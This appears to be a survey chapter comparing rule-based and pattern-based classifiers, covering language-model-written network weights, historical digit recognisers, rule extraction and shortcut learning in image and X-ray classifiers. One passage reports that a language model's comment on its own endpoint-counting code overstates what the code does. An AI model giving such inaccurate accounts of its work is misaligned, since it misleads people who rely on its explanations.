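This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that the model had no rule at all, because one can predict an orbit without knowing about forces. Kepler's laws, published decades before Newton explained them, describe the elliptical shape and timing of orbits. A model that had learned something like these laws might predict positions well and still fail on forces.

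### Weights written by a language model

When a trained network fails to follow a rule, its design may be unable to represent the rule, or training may have failed to find it. One way to tell which is to set the weights without training. People have long done this by hand for small cases, and in 2026 researchers reported that language models can write the weights of small networks directly, which they call *weight-space programming*.

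*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) compares weights written by language models with weights learned through training, using a single network design with 57,289 parameters. The networks played 20 families of unpublished puzzle games, in which a player reads a coloured grid and chooses an action. The language models read each game's source code, but not the levels kept back for testing, and wrote a complete set of weights. They could revise the weights up to three times after seeing the results on the other levels. Lehmann also trained the same design in the usual ways, for example by imitating a program that could solve the levels. An episode is one attempt at a level, from its normal start or from a position a few moves away.

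| How the network got its weights | Episodes solved on held-out levels |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra, the best writer | 56% |
| Written by the three next-best writers | 33–43% |
| Learned from the levels shown to the writers | at most 11% |
| Learned from all levels, including the held-out ones | 90% |

The networks in the last row had trained on the levels used to test them, so their result does not measure generalisation. It does show that this design can play the held-out levels well, so the 11% was not due to a lack of capacity.

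The comparison between writing and learning is unfair because, as Lehmann points out, the writers had read the rules in the source code, whereas the learners saw only 15 to 30 starting positions per family. The result therefore reflects access to information as much as method. It does show that a network design can hold a general solution that training on a modest set of examples does not find.

The gap between written and learned weights was even wider when the appearance of the game changed. Lehmann redrew familiar levels with different colours and shapes, without changing the rules of the game. The score of Astra's written weights fell by 1 percentage point, while that of the best learned weights fell from 92% to 13%. Even the networks trained on every level fell from 90% to 26% when the colours were swapped. If following a rule means that irrelevant changes should not affect the answer,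 the written weights behaved much more like a rule. The writers had been instructed to expect new appearances, so this result also partly reflects what they knew.

Written weights are also very easy to spoil. Random changes of about a ten-millionth of the weights' typical size cut the success rate of a group of written networks from 51% to 31%. The first update of a standard reinforcement learning method, which trains a network by rewarding success, removed most of their ability. This may be one reason training seldom finds such solutions. Training changes the weights in small steps, and weights very close to a working set may hardly work at all.

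For these games, an ordinary program was the better choice. The four best writers' Python programs solved 97 to 100% of the held-out episodes. When the writers could also design the network, their networks solved 68 to 90%, but 93% of the parameters were exactly zero and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann describes these networks as programs in network form.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simple version of the video game Breakout. Astra's network for the game used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Two language models separately translated the network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. By contrast, Claude had made little sense of the middle layers of Ahmed's trained networks.

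Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra to write a classifier for MNIST digits, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Astra was given no tools or images, so it had to rely on what it had already learned about the shapes of digits. In all three attempts it designed a first layer of detectors for strokes, bars, regions of ink and the insides of loops, and a second layer that compared their outputs with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. This is close to what Sanderson had hoped training would produce.

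| Classifier | Accuracy on MNIST test digits |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three attempts | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Same network design, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for classifiers that read digits turned on their side, the results were just as good, at 49.4%, and those networks did badly on upright digits, so Astra was not copying a network it had seen before. It had evidently turned some knowledge of digits into weights, but a template made by averaging training images did much better. Part of the gap must come from Astra working without images, which would have shown it how people draw each digit. Its networks recognised 74 to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23% of the 9s, the digit Nielsen had used to show how hard it is to describe a shape in words.

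## Digit recognisers made of explicit rules and programs

GPT-6 Astra's hand-designed stroke detectors recognised only half of the MNIST digits, but engineers had built working digit readers from similar ideas decades earlier. From the 1970s to the 1990s, many recognisers were *structural*, meaning that they measured the shape of a digit's strokes and then applied rules that a person had written.

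### Thinning a digit to lines

A structural recogniser first sorts the pixels into ink and blank. It then usually thins the strokes, removing pixels from their edges until only lines one pixel wide remain. In this skeleton, an endpoint is a pixel with exactly one inked neighbour among the eight around it, and a junction is a place where three or more lines meet. The program also looks for holes, like the one in the ring on the five-by-five grid.

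These counts already separate some digits. A tidy 8 has two holes and no endpoints, while a tidy 6 has one of each. But a 9 has the same counts as a 6, so the rules must also specify whether the hole is at the top or the bottom. The counts can't distinguish 1, 2, 5 and 7 from one another, because each thins to a single line with two ends. For these digits, the rules have to describe how the line bends.

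Mong and Suen (1983), in *Computer Recognition of Handprinted Characters Based on Syntactic and Semantic Analysis*, turned a character's skeleton into a graph. The nodes were endpoints, junctions and sharp corners, and each link ran in one of eight directions. Their program followed the links and recorded whether each turn was clockwise or anticlockwise. A change from one to the other marked the end of one curve and the start of the next. From the top, a neatly written 2 turns clockwise and then anticlockwise, and a neatly written 5 does the reverse. The rules could also use the depth of a curve and the width of its opening.

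The program classified 99.15% of 6,000 digits correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, so it presumably gave no answer for the other 0.8%. However, only 30 people wrote these digits, so the handwriting varied much less than what a post office receives.

### A ZIP-code reader

Gillies, Gader and colleagues (1989), in *Application of Mathematical Morphology to Handwritten ZIP Code Recognition*, worked with real mail. Their system read ZIP codes, the five- or nine-digit postal codes used in the United States, from images of whole addresses. It had six steps:

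1. Remove the shade of the envelope, try ten thresholds for separating ink from paper, and keep the one that leaves the least speckle. Then thin the strokes and mark their endpoints and junctions.
2. Find the lines of the address.
3. Find the part of a line that is probably the ZIP code.
4. Split digits that touch, for example at a junction or at the notch between two round strokes. Where several splits are plausible, keep more than one.
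5. Find the holes and cavities in each possible digit and compare them with ten models, one per digit.
6. Put the digits together into the most likely ZIP code.

A *cavity* is a blank region with ink on at least three sides, and is named after the side where it opens. A 3 has two west cavities, one above the other. A 2 has a west cavity above an east one, and a 5 has an east cavity above a west one.

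Rules based on cavities are also less brittle than rules that count holes. If that ring lost a pixel on one side, its blank centre would become a cavity opening towards the gap. Whoever wrote the model for 0 could allow for that, but someone has to think of each such case. Gillies and colleagues describe the ten models as "painstakingly crafted", through repeated testing and correction.

The system was tuned on over 2,000 address images and tested on over 1,000 others. It recognised 88.7% of the digits it had separated properly, rejected 10.8% and got 0.5% wrong. Designers of postal readers accept many rejections to avoid a few errors, because a rejected letter goes to a human sorter, while a misread one may go to the wrong town.

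The system read 45.7% of whole ZIP codes correctly, rejected 53.5% and misread 0.8%. Much of this drop comes from having to read all five digits correctly. If each digit has an 88.7% chance of being read correctly, independently of the others, the chance for all five is about 55%, before counting failures to find the ZIP code or separate its digits.

### Rules and statistics on the same digits

Error rates from different collections of handwriting are hard to compare. Kimura and Shridhar (1991), in *Handwritten Numerical Recognition Based on Multiple Algorithms*, avoided this problem by testing written rules and a statistical classifier on the same 17,394 digits, which a French company had collected from 225 people.

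For each row of pixels, their program measured how far the digit's left and right outlines were from the left edge of the frame, without thinning the digit. One rule for an 8 requires that neither outline jumps suddenly, that the digit is less than 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, and that it is narrower in the middle than above and below. It also requires the left outline to bulge outwards before it dips inwards. Each digit could have several rules for different ways of writing it, and 0, 6 and 8 had three each.

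The statistical classifier recognised patterns. It divided the image into 16 zones and, in each zone, counted how often the outline ran in each of four directions. It then compared the resulting 64 numbers with each digit's means and covariances from 3,000 training examples.

The table compares the two methods at similar error rates. "Undecided" covers both rejected digits and those left with more than one possible answer, such as "1 or 7".

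| Method | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 0.17% | 22.43% |
| Statistical classifier | 0.14% | 10.16% |
| Both together | 0.13% | 4.79% |

The statistical classifier left fewer than half as many digits undecided as the rules did. It also had the practical advantage of an adjustable rejection threshold, which the rules lacked. When set to reject hardly any digits, it classified 97.58% correctly and 2.05% incorrectly.

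Even so, the rules helped when combined with the statistical classifier. One method could settle a digit that the other had left undecided, and the system usually rejected a digit when the two disagreed. The combined system left fewer than half as many digits undecided as the statistical classifier alone, with no more errors. The two methods must therefore have had trouble with different digits, which suggests that the rules captured something about shape that the 64 counts missed.

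### The 1989 network

The network that eventually displaced these systems came from AT&T, the American telephone company. The group there had first built a reader that combined classical techniques with a neural network (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988, *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*). A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a network that relied much more on training. It took images of single digits, scaled to a standard size, and learned its own features.

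The 9,298 handwritten digits came from mail passing through Buffalo, New York. LeCun and colleagues used 7,291 of them for training and 2,007 for testing, and added printed digits to both sets. The network had a 1% error rate on the ZIP-code digits when it rejected about 9% of them.

*Integration of Traditional Imaging, Expert Systems, and Neural Network Techniques* (Roman, Gupta and Riordan, 1990) describes a version with 256 input pixels and three hidden layers. The first hidden layer had 12 templates of 5 by 5 pixels, each applied at 64 places in the image, so it had about 20,000 connections but only 300 different template weights. Training took three days on a workstation.

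These figures are close to those of Gillies and colleagues, who had half the error rate and slightly more rejections. But the comparison doesn't show which method was better, because the structural system's figures include only digits that it had separated properly, while the network's test set included some that were ambiguous, unreadable or wrongly labelled.

The methods clearly differed in the work they required. LeCun and colleagues stress that theirs relied more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed processing. To read a new style of 7, they could add examples and retrain, while someone working on a rule system had to write another rule and check that it did not interfere with the others. Roman and colleagues, who wanted to read the amounts on bank cheques, thought it very difficult to write rules for all the styles people use. They also found that written rules worked badly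 with noise.

In favour of rules, they point out that a structural recogniser describes the digit as well as identifying it, while a statistical one only identifies it. They also report that the AT&T group's network, which learned from examples instead of using hand-written rules, did better than methods that compared digits with stored examples only once it had good preprocessing and a large training set.

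### Features written by a language model

Language models can now do much of that writing. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write features as short Python programs that each take an image and return a number. The resulting classifiers, called LeaPR (Learned Programmatic Representations) models, combine the features using *decision trees*. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the number of endpoints is below 1, and each result leads to another test or to a final label, called a leaf.

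Their more accurate method for digits, D-ID3, adapts a classic algorithm for growing such trees. The original algorithm chooses its questions from a fixed list of features, while D-ID3 requests new ones as the tree grows:

1. Start with a single leaf that contains all the training images.
2. Choose the leaf responsible for the most errors.
3. Give the language model the questions that lead to this leaf and the labels of some of the images in it, and ask for features that would tell them apart.
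4. Try these features, and those already proposed for earlier questions on the same path, with different thresholds. Keep the feature and threshold that separate the labels best.
5. Replace the leaf with this question and two new leaves, then return to step 2.

A common measure of how well a question separates the labels is *entropy*, the uncertainty left about an image's label once we know which leaf it is in. For two labels in proportions p and 1 − p, it is

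entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a leaf contains fifty 8s and fifty 5s, so its entropy is 1 bit. If a test that counts endpoints sends 45 of the 8s and five of the 5s to one new leaf and the rest to the other, each new leaf has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a test of a single pixel sends thirty 8s and twenty 5s to one leaf and the rest to the other, each has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The algorithm would choose the endpoint test because it reduces entropy more.

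In one leaf where most images were 8s and 5s, the algorithm did choose an endpoint count. According to the language model's comment on the code, loops such as 0 and 8 have few endpoints, while an open stroke like a 5 has some. Designers of structural recognisers used this kind of reasoning.

The comment may, however, overstate what the code does. It defines an endpoint as an inked pixel with only one inked neighbour and does not mention thinning. At the blunt end of a stroke two pixels wide, each pixel has three inked neighbours, so a program using this definition would find no endpoint there. On thick strokes it would mostly count stray pixels and fine tips. The feature evidently helped to separate the two digits, but a reader who trusts the comment could be wrong about why it helped.

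After up to 1,000 rounds, Poesia and Sampaio kept the features and trained a *random forest* on them. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the training data. For comparison, they also trained two standard convolutional networks and another forest that used the raw pixels.

| Classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) |
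|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (network) | 98.8% | 90.94% |
| ResNet-50 (network) | 98.71% | 89.54% |
| Forest on features from D-ID3 | 96.91% | 88.51% |
| Forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.29% |

The written features removed about 30% of the raw-pixel forest's errors on digits, but they hardly helped with clothes. ResNet-50 still made less than half as many errors on digits as the best LeaPR model. The language model matters too, since the same method with the older GPT-4o-mini reached only 93.71% accuracy on digits, less than the raw-pixel forest.

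Like Astra, GPT-5-mini never saw an image. But here the training images were used to choose which features to keep and how to combine them. General knowledge of what digits look like seems much more useful when it can be corrected using real examples.

Each feature is readable, but the whole classifier is not a short rule. It has 500 trees, each up to 50 comparisons deep, so a single answer can depend on as many as 25,000 comparisons. Someone could check any feature and still be unable to predict how the classifier would label an odd-looking 4.

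Readable features also do not prevent shortcuts. Poesia and Sampaio used their other method, which asks for features useful across the whole dataset, to train a LeaPR model on photographs of land birds and water birds. The background usually matched the kind of bird. The model recognised every land bird in the validation set that had land behind it, but only 84% of those with water behind them. For one of its mistakes, two of the three most influential features measured green vegetation in the centre of the picture. The language model also wrote features describing the bird's colour, but the forest did not use them.

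This fault was easier to find than it would have been in a network, because the descriptions of the features explicitly mentioned vegetation. Finding out that a network relies on the background usually takes a test designed for that purpose, such as Colored MNIST.

### Characters as programs for a pen

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced *Bayesian Program Learning*, which treats each character as a small program for drawing it with pen strokes. The program specifies the number of strokes, the short pen movements that make up each one, and where each stroke begins, for example at the end of an earlier stroke or partway along it. Running the program draws the character with small random changes each time, as when a person writes the same letter twice.

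The system learns the probability of each of these choices from other alphabets. To learn a new character from one image, it thins the image to a skeleton, as the structural recognisers did, and traces ways a pen could have drawn the lines. It keeps the few most probable programs and adjusts them to fit the image better. To classify a second image, it tests how well the programs for each known character can redraw it, and chooses the character whose programs do so best. Analysis by Synthesis works in a similar way, but without explicit strokes.

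Lake and colleagues tested the system on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the one-shot test, a person or program sees one example of each of 20 unfamiliar characters from the same alphabet and must match a new drawing to one of them. Random guesses would be wrong 95% of the time.

| Who or what took the test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
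| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| Network trained to judge whether two images show the same character | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |

Bayesian Program Learning was trained on recordings of pen movements as well as images, while the networks had only images. The gap in performance may therefore be due as much to the extra information as to the use of programs.

Networks soon overtook it on this test. In *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati reported a 1.5% error rate for a network that looks back and forth between two images and learns only from pixels. A high score on the one-shot test therefore does not require a program of strokes. In a 2019 progress report on Omniglot, Lake and colleagues accepted that one-shot classification had improved, though many researchers had used easier versions of the test. They saw less progress on the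 other tasks their system could do, such as drawing new examples and dividing a character into its strokes.

The system describes a character as a set of strokes, and this description is short and abstract, like a rule. But it recognises a character by combining many probabilities, which is closer to recognising patterns, in pen strokes rather than pixels.

### Restating a trained network as rules

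If networks are more accurate and rules are easier to check, it would be useful to train a network and then translate it into rules. One method, *feature-guided analysis*, looks for rules about the network's neurons. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier work on this method using a convolutional network trained on MNIST.

Researchers recorded the activity of neurons in a neural network's last few layers for each training image. They then grew a decision tree that used these values to predict whether the image showed a particular digit, such as a 4. Some of the tree's leaves contained only 4s, and the conditions leading to the largest of these leaves became the rule for 4. Each condition requires one neuron's value to be above or below a threshold.

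*Precision* is the share of images satisfying the rule that are 4s, and *recall* is the share of 4s that satisfy the rule. The rules for the ten single digits and four groups of digits had an average of 23.4 conditions, and they averaged 99.63% precision and 60.30% recall on the test images. A rule is therefore almost always right when it applies, but on average it misses about two-fifths of the images it should cover. The rule for 1 had the highest recall, at 90%, and the rule for 7 had the lowest of any single digit, at 53%.

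These rules explain less than they seem to. For six of the ten digits, the first condition is that the network's final score for that digit is high. A rule that starts "if the score for 4 is above 6.38" mostly repeats the network's answer without explaining how the network reached it. The other conditions concern neurons that nobody has interpreted, so the rules are not about strokes or loops.

For one of the groups, Formica and colleagues looked for a rule that would identify the digits containing a circle, which they took to be 0, 6, 8 and 9. The best rule covered only 30% of them. If a single neuron in the layers they searched had responded to loops of every kind, a rule with one or two conditions should have covered most of these digits. This is some evidence that no such neuron exists there, but it is weak because the group was defined by labels and so included any 6 whose loop was left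 open. A few such digits could keep the method from finding a short rule that was right every time.

Another approach trains the network so that it is already a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) pushes the weights towards whole numbers and limits each neuron's output to between 0 and 1. A neuron that computes x + y − 1, with negative results set to 0, then acts as a logical "and", because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. On one small artificial problem, training produced a two-variable formula that was 97.2% accurate. The test problems were all small tables of data, and one of the training methods failed on those with many informative columns, so the approach is still far from handling images.

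### Rules that do better than their teacher

The third approach copies the network's answers without examining its neurons. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) applied it in *NeuroRule* to medical tables on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They started with random sets of rules of the form "if this measurement is above that value, predict disease". Over 200 generations, a program kept the sets that agreed best with a small trained network, then combined and altered them to make new ones.

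They trained the network only on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range, and kept the patients with extreme values as shifted data. The table averages accuracy over the three diseases and the three ways of dividing the patients.

| Classifier | Familiar data | Shifted data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 86.4% | 77.5% | – |
| Rules that copy the network | 84.4% | 82.5% | about 100 |
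| Rules that copy the network, with a reward for brevity | 84.7% | 82.6% | about 6 |
| Rules learned from the original data | 83.8% | 81.0% | about 114 |

The rules that copied the network did slightly worse than the network in eight of the nine comparisons on familiar data, but better in seven of the nine on shifted data. Most of this robustness seems to come from using simple rules rather than from copying the network, because rules learned directly from the data also did better than the network on extreme patients. Making the rules much shorter did not reduce accuracy on average. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the extra conditions in long rule sets fit noise.

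The rules' better results on shifted data also show that they do not fully describe the network. In one of the heart disease comparisons, the network was right about 71.9% of the extreme patients and the rules about 85.7%, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 14% of these patients. A doctor could reasonably prefer the rules to the network, but should not rely on them to explain what the network would do with an unusual patient.

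In these medical tables, short rules were robust and nearly as accurate as the network, a combination none of the digit recognisers achieved. This is probably because someone had already chosen and measured the inputs. A tumour measurement means the same thing at any size, so a threshold on it can still work for values outside the training range. A threshold on one pixel of a digit is of little use once the digit moves. A rule about digits needs inputs such as the number of holes or endpoints, which a program must first compute from the pixels. That step accounts for most of the length of a digit recogniser and many of its errors. In the LeaPR model, counting endpoints alone took 30 lines of code.

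## What systems in use show about trusting a test score

Researchers who plant a cue in a set of digits, as in Colored MNIST, know what to look for. Developers of classifiers for photographs or medical scans usually collect images from whatever sources they can find, and may not know what else differs between the classes. Some of their classifiers have scored well on standard tests by using cues unrelated to the task.

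Researchers often call such a classifier a "Clever Hans", after a horse that became famous around 1900 because it seemed able to count. The horse was responding to small, unintended movements by the people questioning it.

### Horses and a photographer's caption

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the fine detail in eight overlapping areas of a picture and then takes a weighted sum for each kind of object. They did almost equally well on horses. The network scored 81.60 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45, on a scale where 100 means ranking every picture with a horse above every picture without one.

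Lapuschkin and colleagues used *layer-wise relevance propagation* to find out which parts of a picture mattered. The method starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If one input added 8 to a unit's total and another added 2, the first gets four-fifths of the share. Every pixel ends up with a number, and the numbers add up to the original score. A picture of these numbers is called a heatmap.

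The network's heatmaps picked out the horse and its rider. Some of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest in the bottom left corner, where the photograph had a copyright caption. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the set had one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the caption from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the caption onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse.

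The original test did not reveal this because its photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so a caption predicted a horse in both. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the makers of the dataset had automatically gathered the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and neither they nor the competitors noticed the captions for many years.

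Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the classifier to fail on horse photographs from other collections, but they based this on how it responded to edited pictures, not on its score on a new collection. It would probably still recognise some of them, because four-fifths of the horse photographs in the original collection had no caption, and it could hardly have scored 80 if it had missed all of those. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps automatically, they found that the classifier also used the horse and rider, and the hurdles at riding competitions. It might therefore do well on photographs of show-jumping and badly on photographs of horses in a field.

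The same grouping showed that the network also used a shortcut. The network accepted only square images, so the program filled out wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had not noticed this when they checked the heatmaps by eye.

### X-rays and signs of the hospital

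Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to check what the networks had learned. The usual training set combined 408 X-rays of COVID patients, taken from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from one American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

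DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the *AUC*, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They trained some networks on the usual collection and others on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain, then tested each on both. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from their own sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other collection, which means they lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

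The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Without this check, the drop might have been due to infected patients with normal-looking lungs. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and so could include such patients, whereas X-rays published in papers probably show clear signs of disease. Simpler models had the same drop.

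Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, arrows, and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the X-ray without the disease, the network's estimate of the probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. In the other, it fell only from almost 100% to 99%. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect on either image. These figures come from one pair of X-rays, so they show that the letters can have a large effect, but not how often they determine the network's answer.

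The networks had probably learned some real signs of disease too. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks to make COVID-positive X-rays look negative and vice versa. These networks changed the letters and the borders, but they also made the lungs clearer, as recovery would, or cloudier, as COVID-19 would. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from detecting signs of the disease.

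The original tests missed the problem because their held-out X-rays came from the same two sources as the training X-rays and had the same letters and borders. A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. For example, patients' positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both collections, so a network that relied on it would score higher on both. Even the outside scores of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the networks detected COVID-19.

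There is no evidence here that patients were harmed. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one of them for unclear purposes. Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that collecting better data had a large effect and changing a network's design had little.

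### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images, usually without labels for the developer's task. They then train a small classifier on the model's output for each image. A fault in one foundation model can therefore affect many classifiers.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. It was 88.6% accurate on a test set of 70 X-rays with the disease and 70 without. Of the 70 without, 45 came from the American hospital, and the classifier got all of them right. The other 25 came from the same collection as the COVID cases, and it wrongly flagged ten of them (40%) as COVID. Across all 70, the false-alarm rate was only 14%, which hid the problem.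 Heatmaps for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP treated two COVID X-rays as similar because both had writing on them.

Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with their captions, also relies on text in the pictures. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. After they removed the features in an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it. They attribute the reliance on text more to the training method than to the data, because reading any text in a picture helps a model match it with a caption.

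Foundation models are especially important in pathology, where they describe microscope images of tissue. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that systems built on them have started to match or surpass narrower ones. But laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a recognisable signature. To measure how much this matters, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, gave ten models 2,000 images from five medical centres and five types of cancer. For each image they found the 50 others that the model described most similarly, and calculated

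robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If 30 of an image's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. Across all the images, only one model scored above 1, at 1.2.

A network can encode information without using it, as with the digit positions that Gilboa and Gur-Ari found. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the mistakes of a simple classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the neighbours that led to a wrong answer would come from the same centre as the image. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre, so the centre's signature was contributing to the errors.

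*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues compared 20 pathology models and found that those trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. None of the models was fully robust, even after corrections for staining and differences between centres.

Further training can also help. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models extra training designed to make them ignore scanners and stains. The models' average score on a later version of the index, where 1 is full robustness, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and they generally did better on other tasks too. Before the extra training, Phikon-v2's descriptions of tissue from five Dutch centres clustered by centre. Afterwards they clustered by whether the tissue was tumour or normal, although none of the centres had supplied images for the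 extra training. The gain varied between models, and the older Phikon reached only 0.63.

Using a larger model doesn't guarantee a better result either. In their work on texture, Şirin and colleagues found that DINOv3, a general model with 840 million parameters, largely avoided the shortcut of using gradual changes in brightness across an image, while CLIP relied on them heavily. On images of bowel tissue, the specialised foundation model CONCH was 82% accurate. A network less than a tenth of its size, trained from scratch, reached 84%, or 88% after the researchers removed the most gradual changes in brightness from the images. The best foundation model they tested on this task reached 90%.

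### Fifty networks with the same score

If a shortcut is by far the best cue in the training data, every network trained on that data should learn it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that other faults vary by chance between training runs. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on new data from the same source. The network a developer gets may depend on the *random seed*, a number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training.

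"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports tests of 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50. The copies were all trained on the photograph collection ImageNet and differed only in their random seed. The tests used ordinary photographs, altered ones, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
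|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by half a point on ordinary photographs and about 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its score on the altered images. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. Part of that increase comes from lower accuracy, since two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

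A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection, did better on every test. On pixelated images it averaged 55.5%, and its copies' scores varied less than those of the ResNet-50 copies. But its copies' scores varied more on images with changed contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system designed for clinics that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random start of their final training. The versions performed similarly on photographs from camera types in the training data but varied more on a type that was not. A clinic with a new type of camera would therefore need to test the version it planned to use, because a good result for another version might not carry over.

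Seeds also matter when choosing between systems. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of papers on classifying medical images had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming to outperform another method. When its simulations include the variation between seeds, such a claim needs more evidence.

### What each kind of evidence supports

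A test score is one of several reasons someone might have to trust a classifier. The table compares it with the others.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main cost | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on images from the same source | The average error rate on more images from that source | Labelled images | Other sources, and small groups within the same source |
| Tests under named changes | The error rate under those changes, at the strengths tested | Knowing which changes to try, and collecting or making the images | Changes that nobody thought of |
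| An understood mechanism | How the classifier will answer inputs that nobody has tested | Long expert work, so far mostly on small networks | Parts of the network that the explanation leaves out |
| A proof for a bounded set of inputs | The absence of exceptions anywhere in the set | Heavy computation, often for each image | The edge of the set |

A same-source test is easy to run and precise for what it measures. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 1%, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. But the result is an average, and in Kauffmann and colleagues' test, 45 easy X-rays were enough to hide the false alarms.

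D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to go further, and the X-ray studies used all of them. Researchers can score each group of images separately, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with their two sources. They can test on images from elsewhere, such as the Spanish hospitals. They can also change a single thing in an image, such as the side marker, and compare the model's outputs before and after. This last method gives the clearest evidence about a particular cue, but the experimenter has to suspect that cue already.

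Heatmaps are useful mainly for suggesting what to suspect. They show where a classifier's evidence lies but not what the classifier does with it, so they explain much less than an understood mechanism such as the formula for the network that adds modulo 113. Closer investigation can take longer than building the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers each took about five hours to train, while the networks that altered X-rays to look like the opposite class took about a week each.

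A proof is the only evidence in the table that rules out every exception, but someone has to decide what to prove. The MNIST network with a mathematical guarantee, for example, usually kept its answer even when a permitted change had turned one digit into another. The right set of inputs would be even harder to define for X-rays, because nobody has a mathematical description of all the images another hospital's equipment might produce.

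### When patterns are good enough

If new inputs resemble the training data, the same-source score is the figure a user needs, and it matters little whether the classifier follows a rule. The AT&T network did well on digits from the same post office that supplied its training digits.

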